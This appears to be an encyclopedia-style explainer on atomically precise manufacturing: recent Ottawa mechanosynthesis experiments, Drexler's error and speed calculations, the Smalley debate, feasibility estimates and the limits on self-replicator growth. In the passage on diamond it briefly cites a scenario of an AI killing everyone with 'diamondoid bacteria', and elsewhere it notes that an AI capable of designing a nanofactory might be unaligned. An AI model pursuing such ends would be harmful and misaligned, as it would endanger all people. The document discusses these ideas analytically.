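# Is artificial intelligence needed to make atomically precise manufacturing safe?

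## What is atomically precise manufacturing, and what is AI supposed to do for it?

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM), called molecular manufacturing in older texts, is a proposed technology in which molecular machines would place reactive molecules under program control to build products specified down to the atom. The American engineer Eric Drexler outlined the idea in *Molecular engineering* (1981), arguing that chemists who learned to design proteins could then build machinery that positions reactive groups with atomic precision. He popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody has built such a system, and scientists disagree about whether anyone can. Since the late 1990s, several writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued that APM would put human survival at risk and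 that advanced AI should arrive first. That view is often conflated with the stronger claim that nobody could make APM safe without AI.

### From feedstock to product

In ordinary chemistry, a chemist mixes reagents in a flask, where the molecules collide at random, and uses temperature and catalysts to favour the wanted reaction. APM would instead use mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds the reacting molecules, brings them together at a chosen place and angle, and makes the bond by mechanical movement.

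Laboratories can already do this a few atoms at a time. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa attached pairs of carbon atoms to a silicon chip. The chip hung above a surface covered with upright "tool" molecules, each with a carbon pair at its tip under a protective iodine atom. The team stripped two hydrogen atoms from the chip at the chosen spot, leaving two reactive sites, and knocked the iodine off one tool. They then switched off the voltage and repeatedly brought the chip and tool together, up to 50 picometres closer each time, until a bond formed. When the team pulled the two apart, the carbon pair broke away from the tool and stayed on the chip. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, at four degrees above absolute zero.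 Across four related structures, between 84% and 97% of attempts gave the intended result. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at the same company also did the reverse, using a redesigned tool to pull silicon out of the surface in all 163 attempts.

A nanofactory is a proposed fixed machine, desktop-sized or larger, that would do this kind of work with enormous numbers of machines at once and could make the parts of further nanofactories. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who also co-wrote both Ottawa papers, summarises Drexler's 1992 design. In this design, small organic molecules enter in solution, and a sorting mechanism picks out the wanted kinds and turns them to face the same way. Mills with belts and rollers then press reactive fragments together the same way each time, making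 standard blocks up to about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. Computer-controlled arms join the blocks into larger pieces, which larger and slower arms join in turn. Drexler calls this convergent assembly. The whole cycle takes ten stages and about an hour to turn molecules into a product that weighs about a kilogram and measures about 20 centimetres.

The design needs so many machines because atoms are so small. Chris Phoenix calculated in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) that one fabricator adding a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram. A kilogram of carbon holds about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so placing them one by one within 10,000 seconds, at a million a second per arm, takes some 5 × 10^15 arms. Freitas and Merkle estimate that thousands of arms would fit into a cubic micron, so the arms would fill no more than about a teaspoon,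 though conveyors, drives and cooling would need additional space. The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) says each arm would have to be accurate to about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a small atom, in at least three directions of movement, and lists power and control among the unsolved problems.

### The ribosome as a natural example

Every living cell contains machines that build molecules by following a program. Freitas and Merkle describe one of these, the ribosome, as the only programmable nanoscale positional assembler in existence. Its program is a strand of messenger RNA copied from the cell's DNA, on which each group of three chemical letters stands for one of twenty amino acids. Carrier molecules bring the amino acids, and a carrier docks at the ribosome's entry site when its letters match the next group on the strand. The ribosome then bonds the growing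 chain of amino acids to the new one, moves about 1.3 nanometres along the strand and ejects the empty carrier. A bacterial ribosome adds 15 to 40 amino acids a second and gets about one in 2,000 wrong.

The ribosome shows that molecular machinery can carry out programmed assembly, but it is much weaker evidence for the nanofactory. The carriers that bring its amino acids drift through water, whereas a mature nanofactory would work dry and would have to move every molecule mechanically. The ribosome always makes a chain, which then folds by itself into something soft. Drexler envisions making stiff solids such as diamond, with each device performing a million operations a second at an error rate of one in a trillion. At the ribosome's error rate, nearly one in five chains of 400 amino acids would contain a mistake. Cells can tolerate that, but a machine with trillions of interlocking parts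 probably couldn't work with so many errors. Even one error in a trillion would leave tens of trillions of misplaced atoms in a kilogram of carbon, so *Nanosystems* has sections on redundancy and on mechanisms that stop when they fail.

The ribosome also does not copy itself. It needs other enzymes to make its RNA, which is its most important component. The economic case for the nanofactory depends on a machine that can make all of its own parts.

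### Other things that go by the name of nanotechnology

Most of what people now call nanotechnology has little to do with atomically precise manufacturing. The US government defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, which includes work on coatings, fine particles and carbon nanotubes. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief investigation by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now named Coefficient Giving, set such work aside because it does not allow programmable manufacture of large objects. The investigators also knew of no argument that it could cause a global catastrophe. Product names can mislead too. ATLANT 3D sells a machine named Nanofabricator Pro, which, according to *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* (2026), deposits extremely thin amounts of material at chosen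 spots so that researchers can test new materials for chips. The machine has no arms that hold molecules and cannot build a copy of itself.

Drexler's own early writing caused confusion too. *Engines of Creation* described assemblers, tiny mobile machines that would bond atoms into almost anything natural law permits. Some would be replicators, which copy themselves. Free-living replicators would do this using materials found in nature, as bacteria do, and the "grey goo" scenario is the fear that they might consume the biosphere. A nanofactory, by contrast, stays in place and needs power, cooling and feedstock from outside. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler said that grey goo has nothing to do with factory-style machinery, and that the standard of proof in *Engines of Creation* was less conservative than in *Nanosystems*.

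Nanofactories would depend less on outside supplies than this suggests, however. In the same conversation, Drexler suggested that a chemical processor could extract the necessary elements from local materials, even in places without industry, and that a nanofactory could take carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen from the air. If so, a government could not control nanofactories by controlling their feedstock.

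### What *Nanosystems* claims for it

Open Philanthropy reproduces a list of thirteen capabilities from the book. They are based on calculations, and several would matter a lot for safety.

One proposed capability of atomically precise manufacturing is assembling a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours. An engineer could send a data file to the machine in the morning, test the result after lunch and run a corrected version the same day, whether the object was a water pump or a weapon.

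Another is a production system that can double its own capital stock in the same time. Ten doublings would take about 28 hours and turn a kilogram of machinery into a tonne, if energy, feedstock and cooling kept pace. Drexler gave Open Philanthropy a faster figure. Parts spaced a nanometre apart and moving at 10 centimetres a second allow 100 million reactions a second in each device. Even after cutting that rate by a factor of 100 to allow for the rest of the system, he found that a nanofactory could make the parts of another metre-scale nanofactory in about 1,000 seconds. Self-copying would also make the products cheap. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares them to the potato, a marvel of molecular machinery that sells for less than a dollar a pound because potatoes make more potatoes. With a mature technology the price of materials would dominate the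 basic cost of production, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts that at 10 to 50 cents a kilogram in the prices of its day.

The list also includes components with a tensile strength above 5 × 10^10 pascals. *From Feynman to Nanofactories*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes building materials 50 to 100 times stronger and lighter than steel, and a cheap personal spacecraft comparable to a van. The list also has computers that carry out 10^16 instructions per second per watt. Drexler estimated in 2015 that APM could cut the power needed for a given computation by a factor of roughly a million. That would make far more computing available to AI developers, among others, so APM could speed up the development of the AI that is supposed to make it safe.

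### What "misaligned" means for a factory

Writers on AI call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what people intended. A nanofactory has no goals, so the term "misaligned molecular manufacturing" is looser and means APM whose products or behaviour go against human interests. A design might contain a fault that nobody noticed, or a terrorist might order a weapon that works exactly as specified. An arms race can also harm human interests, if rival governments each build weapons they would prefer nobody had.

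What AI would have to do depends heavily on which of these dangers one fears. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that APM carries no risk of large unintended physical consequences and that anyone who made a dangerous product with it would have to do so on purpose. His preferred safeguard is the restricted nanofactory, which can produce only a narrow range of goods, and he thinks ensuring that people build only safe ones is mainly an institutional task. If he is right, an AI that searched designs for hidden faults would address the smallest part of the danger. Addressing the larger part would require restraining people, some of whom would control AI of their own.

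### The claim, in five premises

The case that AI is needed to make APM safe runs as follows.

1. APM is feasible: someone could eventually build nanofactories with something like the capabilities above.
2. APM could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that kills humanity or permanently and drastically reduces what it could become.
3. Ordinary safeguards, such as restricted factories, inspection, treaties and conventional defences, are not enough to prevent this.
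4. AI would be enough, alone or together with those safeguards.
5. The risk that AI itself brings is worth taking for the sake of that protection.

Each premise can fail separately, with different consequences. If the first is false, there is nothing to make safe. The third is the claim that AI is needed, so a single adequate safeguard that uses no AI would refute it. If the third is true and the fourth is false, the sensible conclusion is that nobody should build APM, with or without AI. The fifth is a comparison, and someone who accepts the other four may still reject it because they think AI would add more danger than it removes.

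The weaker claim, that it would be better for AI to come first, does not need the third premise. It requires only that the total risk be lower if AI arrives before atomically precise manufacturing than if it arrives after. Restricted factories and treaties might reduce the danger to a tolerable level, and AI might reduce it further. AI would then be useful for safety but not necessary. Evidence for the weaker claim is easier to find, but it does not prove the stronger one.

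### Which AI, and needed for what

On the most demanding reading, an aligned superintelligence must exist before APM does. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Aligned AI, called "friendly AI" in older texts, reliably pursues what its makers or humanity intend. This definition is awkward here because an AI that faithfully served one side in an arms race would count as aligned with its makers, yet it might make the race worse.

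On a less demanding reading, making APM safe requires only narrower AI tools. Engineers would use them to design products and to check each design file before a factory ran it, and inspectors would use them to watch for unlicensed factories. These tools would not have to outperform people in every field, and they could arrive together with APM instead of years ahead. The two readings need different evidence. For example, if no team of engineers could check a design with trillions of parts by hand, that would be a good reason to want checking software, but it would be almost no evidence about whether the world must wait for a superintelligence.

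Both readings concern safety and differ from the claim that people need AI to build APM at all. The Foresight Institute's argument for AI is about productivity. It expects product design to be perhaps the largest cost of a nanofactory's output and wants machines that could design new products thousands of times faster than human teams. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that automated research might bring APM much closer.

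AI already helps with work at this scale. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States learned to nudge molecules across a copper surface with a microscope tip. It arranged 37 of them in a honeycomb pattern in 25 hours and about 900 iterations, though an operator sometimes had to repair the tip. This is far from a nanofactory, because each move took about a minute and the result was a flat pattern.

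AI may not be indispensable to building APM systems. In 2015, Drexler recommended preparatory work to Open Philanthropy that consisted of a design language, a compiler, chemical modelling and a catalogue of parts, all of which programmers can write by conventional means. If he was wrong about that and only AI could manage the engineering, AI would have to come before APM. That order alone would not protect anyone, because an AI capable of designing a nanofactory might not be aligned, and its owners might not use it to guard against what the factory makes.

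## Can atomically precise manufacturing be built?

Nobody has come close to building a nanofactory, although no known law of physics has been shown to rule one out. Drexler's case consists of calculations about machines made from stiff, dry, diamond-like material. Most of his critics accept the physics but doubt that the chemistry would work, or that today's laboratories have any way to get to such machines. Since late 2025 a company in Ottawa has published experiments that answer some of the oldest objections, though its largest structure so far contains 18 carbon atoms.

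### Stiffness, heat and speed

All molecules vibrate at room temperature. A machine built to bond a molecule to one atom and not to its neighbour has to keep that vibration well below the distance between atoms. Drexler's solution is to make the machine stiff. He writes in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that careful design can typically give a part a stiffness above 20 newtons per metre. At 20 newtons per metre, a push of two billionths of a newton moves the part by 0.1 nanometres.

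The typical size of the vibration, σ, follows from the temperature and the stiffness:

σ = √(kT / kₛ)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and kₛ is the stiffness. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. Dividing this by a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre and taking the square root gives 0.014 nanometres, about a tenth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond.

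The more important figure is how often the part strays much further than that. Drexler takes 0.15 nanometres as a typical tolerance. Bending the part that far takes ½ × 20 × (1.5 × 10^-10)² = 2.25 × 10^-19 joules, which is 54 times kT. If the part can move sideways in two directions, the chance of finding it outside the tolerance at any moment is e^-54, or about 3 × 10^-24.

That result depends strongly on the stiffness. Drexler also proposed a tool for pulling hydrogen atoms off a surface. He estimated the sideways stiffness of its tip at only about 6 newtons per metre, because the tool is long and thin. The same calculation then gives 16 times kT and a chance of about one in 12 million. Making the tip about a third as stiff therefore makes it some sixteen orders of magnitude less reliable, and a stiffer arm behind it would not help. Drexler suggested bracing the base of the tool instead,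 which he estimated would raise its stiffness to 65 newtons per metre.

His figures for mature systems range from one error in 10^12 operations to one in 10^15. The first machines could make errors much more often. Freitas and Merkle describe his "minimal assembler", a device about 100 nanometres across with some 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, which could work with one error in 10^8 operations. If each operation placed one atom, the machine would make about one mistake for every five copies of itself.

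The claim about speed comes from a scaling rule. Mechanical parts can move at roughly the same speed whatever their size, so small ones finish each movement sooner. An arm a metre long that moves at a metre per second makes about one stroke a second, while an arm a micron long moving at the same speed makes about a million. By this reasoning, a kilogram of nanoscale machinery could process about a million times as much material as a kilogram of ordinary machinery in the same time.

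All this is standard physics, but the error calculation covers only mistakes caused by thermal vibration. A molecule can be in exactly the right place and still react in the wrong way.

### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, made the best-known attack on the feasibility of atomically precise manufacturing in *Scientific American* in September 2001. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, he wrote that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers". He raised two objections, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". The first was that an assembler placing one atom would also have to control the other atoms around the reaction site, and that manipulators made of atoms are too thick to fit into so small a space. The second was that the atom would bond to the manipulator and could not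 be released.

Drexler replied in an open letter. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the exchange that followed as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and don't need to be handled separately. He added that enzymes and ribosomes already work without fingers.

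Smalley then turned to chemistry, arguing that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water, and nobody can use enzymes in water to make a silicon crystal, steel or titanium. If they worked dry, he said, Drexler had to explain a kind of chemistry that chemists had never found. (Smalley overstated the need for water, since some enzymes also work in nearly dry organic solvents, although they do not make steel there either.) Drexler replied that conveyors and positioning devices would replace solvent and random motion, and would prevent most side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If a set of conditions gave the wrong product, the designer would choose other conditions or another product. In his last letter, Smalley conceded that molecules react when a robot arm pushes them together, but he said that it would usually be the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that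 worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

In the Ottawa experiments, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues pulled single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface with no voltage applied, succeeding in 27 of 28 trials (*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, 2025). They calculated that when the tool is too far away, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts holds the hydrogen in place. That is some 3,000 times the thermal energy (kT) at the temperature of the experiment, so heat alone would essentially never move the atom. As the tool approaches, the barrier shrinks to nothing and the hydrogen jumps across, because its energy is about 2 electronvolts lower on the tool. The atom sticks to the tool, as Smalley expected, but in this experiment the chemists wanted it to.

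Placing atoms is harder because the tool must hold them less firmly than the surface does. Blue and colleagues tried to leave carbon pairs on bare silicon. They calculated that the carbon bonded almost equally strongly to the tool (5.21 electronvolts) and the surface (5.18 electronvolts). The carbon stayed on the surface in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%, and the tool often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then replaced the germanium atom at the top of the tool with carbon, which makes a stronger bond, and shortened the tool's legs. This is the tool that removed silicon on every attempt. Cowie and colleagues kept the original tool but used silicon coated with hydrogen everywhere except at the two target atoms. A single carbon pair landed correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%.

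Smalley was therefore right that pushing molecules together often gives the wrong reaction, though a chemist can sometimes fix this by changing the conditions, as Drexler argued. The "fingers" objections have failed, but the short list of reactions is still a fair objection. In these experiments it contains four: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding a carbon pair to silicon, and adding a carbon pair to carbon already there.

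### Soft machines, hard machines and the range of materials

The British physicist Richard Jones agrees that sophisticated molecular machines are possible, because cells are full of them, but he disagrees about what they prove. At a 2005 debate in Nottingham, recorded in *Nanotechnology* (Scott, Jones and Moriarty 2005), he pointed out that the machines in cells are floppy and work in water, where inertia hardly matters. Force there equals friction times velocity plus a random push from the surrounding molecules, rather than mass times acceleration as in Newton's law. Surfaces that touch also tend to stick.

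Jones argued that evolution produced machinery that makes use of random motion and stickiness. In self-assembly, random motion moves the parts around until matching sticky surfaces meet. Muscle molecules change shape because water molecules hit them. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel, converts energy with more than 95% efficiency. Drexler instead treats vibration and stickiness as problems and designs around them with stiff materials. Jones doubted that this was the better way to build at that scale.

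He limited the argument to warm, wet surroundings and said that a cold vacuum imposes different constraints, so it is a stronger objection to tiny robots in the bloodstream than to a sealed nanofactory. John Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology engineer, drew the opposite conclusion from the same enzyme. ATP synthase contains a motor and a turning shaft, and bacteria have propellers, while cats and dogs have no wheels. He reasoned that physics must favour mechanical engineering at the nanoscale, since evolution made rotating machinery there and almost nowhere else. He showed a simulated planetary gear that could transmit power with over 90% efficiency, although its shafts flexed and made the output oscillate. The simulation was of a finished gear, so it did not show how to make one.

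Jones's more serious challenge is that nobody has explained in detail how the soft, wet molecular machines that chemists can make today would build the first hard, dry ones. Drexler's plan, as he described it to Smalley, is to use self-assembly to make simple machines in solution, use these to gain limited control over where reactions happen, and then use that control to make better machines. In his summary of the physics, Drexler admits that stiff structures, which he chose because they are the easiest to model, will be among the hardest to synthesise. Researchers must therefore choose between designs they might soon build and designs whose behaviour they can calculate with confidence. This is probably the weakest point of his case, since nearly all of its impressive figures are for machines that nobody yet knows how to start making.

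Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms with probe microscopes, accepted that mechanosynthesis could work on some surfaces. In an exchange of letters with the nanofactory designer Chris Phoenix, he questioned whether it would extend to the wide range of materials that its advocates promised. Each surface has its own chemistry, and neighbouring atoms may rearrange when a tool adds or removes an atom, so a procedure that works on silicon may not work on other materials.

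The Ottawa team has since seen such shifts. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from two adjacent rows, the remaining atoms spontaneously paired up across the gap. In another structure, several pairs appeared to form while the microscope was scanning. Simulations can reproduce the end states, so a designer could perhaps plan for them, but would have to repeat that work for each new material.

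How much this matters depends on what one wants to build. Drexler told Smalley that mechanosynthesis could yield metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes. A nanofactory might need far fewer materials, because stiff hydrocarbons alone would be enough for many of its positioning devices. If Moriarty is right, a machine could perhaps still copy much of its own structure but be unable to make most of the products people expect from it.

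### What two official reviews concluded

Soon after the Smalley exchange, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported in *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) that they had heard no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They based this on the lack of support in peer-reviewed literature and the lack of interest among mainstream scientists and companies, and made no calculation of their own. Their conclusion did not cover fixed nanofactories, which do not replicate themselves.

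The US National Academies examined Drexler's work more closely because Congress had asked for a study of whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was feasible. *A Matter of Size* (2006) accepted that the performance of such systems can be calculated, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency they would achieve. It recommended funding experiments that could test the models. Drexler mentions that the Academies reviewed his analysis, but the committee neither endorsed nor refuted his numbers. Twenty years later, its conclusion still seems about right, except that some of the experiments have now been done.

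### From xenon atoms to carbon chains

Scientists have been moving single atoms since 1989, when Don Eigler's group at IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials on nickel at 4 kelvin. The xenon atoms rested on the metal without chemically bonding to it. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee at Cornell made a chemical bond at 13 kelvin. They picked up a carbon monoxide molecule with a microscope tip, carried it to an iron atom and released it there, using electric current to pick it up and release it. In 2003 a Japanese group removed and replaced single silicon atoms at 78 kelvin by mechanical contact alone. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, counts that as one of the most important results in the field because it showed that bonds could be made purely mechanically. He calls the period that followed an experimental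 dark age.

One line of work did continue, with commercial backing. A microscope tip removes chosen atoms from the hydrogen coating on a silicon surface, and a gas then reacts only at the bare spots. Zyvex Labs in Texas sells equipment for this, and researchers have used the method to make transistors that work with a single phosphorus atom. The tip controls where the reaction happens, but the gas molecules land at random angles. Barrera and colleagues note that precise placement has succeeded with only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic. Zyvex's technique is closer to very fine lithography than to a machine that holds and places its own building blocks.

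The Ottawa project, run by CBN Nano Technologies, set out to build that kind of machine. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), the government put $40 million into the $220 million project, whose stated aim is atomically precise manufacturing on a commercial scale. CBN Nano Technologies is a sister company of the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes and passports, and the first planned use of the technology was in security features that forgers cannot copy.

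The company's main advance was to solve an old problem with microscope tips. Nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of an ordinary tip are arranged, so a reaction that works once may fail the next time. The team reversed the setup by making the tip the building site. They etched a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall and heated it to 1,200 °C, which left a clean, flat crystal terrace tens of nanometres across at its peak. The upright tool molecules below serve as the sharp points, and each one produces an image of the terrace as the pyramid passes over it. After using a molecule, the team moves to a fresh one and returns to the same atoms on the terrace.

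With this arrangement Cowie and colleagues also began to build away from the surface. They placed two carbon pairs side by side on silicon, then added another pair to each, making two four-carbon chains standing side by side. The four steps succeeded in 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of attempts, so the whole sequence would succeed about 70% of the time. Of the 351 attempts, 24 failed. In nine of these the tool took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site, in one it probably took a silicon atom, and three produced the same unwanted carbon structure. Nobody could explain the other eleven. Thermal vibration, the subject of Drexler's error calculation, accounts for at most some of these failures, and at 4 kelvin a part of given stiffness vibrates nearly nine times less than at room temperature.

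Some of the results are encouraging. The carbon pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. The redesigned silicon-removal tool worked in all 100 attempts at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team used it to cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten atoms in sequence, and also corrected a mistake by picking up a stray silicon atom. The team images the site after each attempt, so it can catch an error before building on it. This might be much harder for a machine performing a million operations a second.

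### DNA and protein machines

The wet route, which Drexler proposed in 1981, uses biological molecules. Its most developed technique is DNA origami, in which a strand of around 7,000 bases folds into a shape that the designer has encoded in its sequence. Researchers have used it to make boxes, gears and rotors. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, report that even a very small batch contains about 10^12 copies, far more than a microscope tip could make.

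DNA origami has been described as atomically precise, but that is true only in a loose sense. A typical flat piece has about 200 separate attachment points in 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres, so the points are six or seven nanometres apart. Drexler's machines would have to place molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres. DNA could serve as a frame for holding finer tools, but by itself it is too coarse and too soft to do mechanosynthesis.

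Chemists have also made an artificial machine that works a little like a ribosome. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a molecular ring that travels along a thread, picks up amino acids in the order it meets them and joins them into a chain. Each machine made three bonds, taking about twelve hours per bond. The group ran about 10^18 of them at once and obtained milligrams of product. The thread carries the amino acids, so the chemists have to build the sequence into it beforehand, and the ring cannot make another ring. Protein design has advanced much faster, partly because of AI tools, but designers have mostly produced structures, and no protein machine can yet position arbitrary reactive molecules.

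### The distance still to go

| System | Operations per second, per device | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's mature device (calculated) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^12 to 1 in 10^15 |
| Drexler's minimal assembler (calculated) | – | up to 1 in 10^8 |
| Bacterial ribosome | 15 to 40 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Ottawa, adding carbon pairs | probably below 0.01 | 3% to 16% |
| Ottawa, removing silicon | probably below 0.01 | none in 163 attempts |
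| Leigh's artificial machine | about 0.00002 | – |

The speeds for Ottawa are estimates. The team takes a new image after every small step towards the surface, and such images usually take a minute or more. The experiments are therefore at least a hundred million times slower than the claimed speed. This gap is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks, because a laboratory microscope has to move a large body to shift a tiny tip, whereas Drexler's scaling rule applies to arms that are themselves tiny.

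The gap in reliability is more worrying. Adding carbon would have to become several million times more reliable for even the minimal assembler. Removing silicon worked in all 163 attempts, but a process that fails once in a few hundred attempts would often do the same. Demonstrating an error rate as low as one in 10^8 would require about 300 million attempts without a failure, which would take about a thousand years at present speeds.

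The remaining gap is in complexity. Freitas and Merkle describe Drexler's robot arm as 100 nanometres long, with 49 parts not counting its base. Rintamaki puts it at four million atoms. He lists five milestones: mechanosynthesis of any kind, three-dimensional structures, motors, assemblers and a first object large enough to see. The Ottawa chains are a start on three-dimensional structures. Nobody has made a motor by mechanosynthesis.

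### The dispute over diamond

In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, reviewed the research on building diamond-like structures in this way. He was responding to Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI kills everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", and he found the supporting science thin. A small group had done most of the work, nearly all of it was computer simulation, and it had largely stalled. Nobody had built a piece of diamond atom by atom. Rintamaki, who is far more hopeful about the technology, agrees with this account of the research. He knew of no published experiment that had directly followed up the theoretical set of tools for building diamond that Freitas and Merkle published in 2008.

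One answer is that the Ottawa project was under way throughout, with Freitas and Merkle among its scientists, but had published little. Its 2026 results show that the field was more active than it looked in 2023, and they include the carbon placement that was missing then. They don't overturn the review, though, because two-carbon and four-carbon chains on silicon are not diamond, in which every carbon atom bonds to four others in a rigid lattice.

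Another answer is that the danger does not depend on diamond. A machine made of protein, or of some material nobody has yet considered, might work just as well, and an AI much better at chemistry than people might find a way that people missed. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks the failure of diamond would rule out every dangerous nanomachine. But Drexler calculated strength, speed and reliability for stiff materials, so anyone who gives up diamond has to redo those calculations.

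### Three grades of feasibility

Much of the argument is easier to follow if we specify how ambitious a machine is meant. In 2022 the researcher Ben Snodin distinguished three levels of APM. Core APM is any system of atomically precise nanoscale machinery that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. Complex APM is much closer to the nanofactory, with intricate, stiff machinery that works in a vacuum at high speed and passes its output to larger and larger assembly systems. Consequential APM can also make a wide range of high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and each kilogram of its machinery can make a kilogram of product within three days. The factory described in *Nanosystems* would be about 26 times faster than that.

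Snodin regarded core APM as certainly feasible, because the ribosome is an example of it. He put the probability that complex APM is feasible at about 50%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, but thought that the limited choice of atoms and atomic sizes might leave designers without workable parts. If complex APM is possible, he put the chance that consequential APM is also possible at 10% to 50%, since the machines might be too unreliable or too expensive to maintain. Together these estimates give consequential APM a probability of 5% to 25%. He guessed a 20% to 70% chance that any nanotechnology of similar power is possible, including kinds that rely less on stiff parts and mechanical positioning.

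These are one person's estimates of what a sufficiently advanced civilisation could ever build, and Snodin called them unstable and based on shallow thinking. They also predate the Ottawa results, which should raise the probability of complex APM somewhat because they show that people can mechanically make and break chosen covalent bonds and repeat the process at the same site. The results have much less bearing on whether a factory could do this cheaply enough to meet Snodin's highest grade. The argument about existential risk requires that grade or something equally powerful.

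## Could self-replicating machines destroy the biosphere?

Self-replicating machines could perhaps destroy the biosphere, but almost certainly not by accident. Physical law allows free-living replicators, since bacteria are an example, but the grey goo scenario requires a machine that replicates so much better than bacteria that nothing can stop it. Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Drexler, who first warned about the scenario, came to believe that building one would take a difficult and deliberate engineering effort, so the remaining worry is that someone might attempt it.

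### Thirty-six doublings

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined artificial "plants" that would crowd out real ones and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that would spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. In a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, he argued that replicators would outcompete organisms because their components would be better, just as the first transistor computers soon outperformed the best vacuum-tube computers. He added that a simple laboratory accident could start the disaster.

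The arithmetic comes from a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint. Drexler assumed a replicator of a billion atoms, a generous allowance, since he counted fewer than 150 million in its parts. If it places a million atoms a second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings:

2^36 = 68,719,476,736

By then, one machine would have become about 69 billion. If each contained a billion carbon atoms, it would weigh only 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, and the whole population would weigh little more than a milligram. At the same pace, the population would reach a tonne after about 18 hours, match the mass of all living things after 30 and outweigh the Earth after 38.

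The last figure is absurd. Some bacteria divide about as fast, every 15 to 20 minutes in good conditions, and they have not outweighed the Earth in more than three billion years. A doubling time describes growth when food, energy and room are plentiful, as in Drexler's own example of a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. It doesn't show how long those conditions will last.

### Food, distance and regrowth

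*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first attempt to quantify these limits. "Ecophagy" is Freitas's word for eating an ecosystem. He began with a machine smaller and faster than Drexler's. It contained 70 million atoms and copied itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, one such machine and its copies could convert the biosphere into more copies in a little over two hours.

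Freitas expected self-replicating machines to consume living things, which supply both carbon and energy, because rock contains very little usable energy. A square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter on average, with at least ten times as much recoverable energy as the visible sunlight that falls on it in a working day. Machines that lived on rock and sunlight instead would be much slower. Even if they covered all the world's land, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere. Burning every living thing would use only about 0.5% of the available oxygen, so oxygen would not run out. Diamond stores more energy than flesh or wood, so the machines might have to burn some of the living matter to turn the rest into diamond, which would destroy both parts.

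Scarce chemical elements could also slow copying. Published designs for diamond-like machine parts contain 4% to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body contains about 0.2%. Freitas calculated that waiting for sulphur could make copying 19 to 41 times slower, increasing a copying time of 100 seconds to about 30 to 70 minutes. This is a fairly weak limit, because a different design might need less of the scarce element.

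Small airborne machines would travel at about the speed of the wind, which Freitas took as 10 metres per second. At that speed, a population that started in one place would need three weeks to a month to reach the other side of the world. He pointed out that releasing machines in many places could largely remove this delay. Distance therefore protects much better against an accident, which would normally begin in one laboratory, than against an attack.

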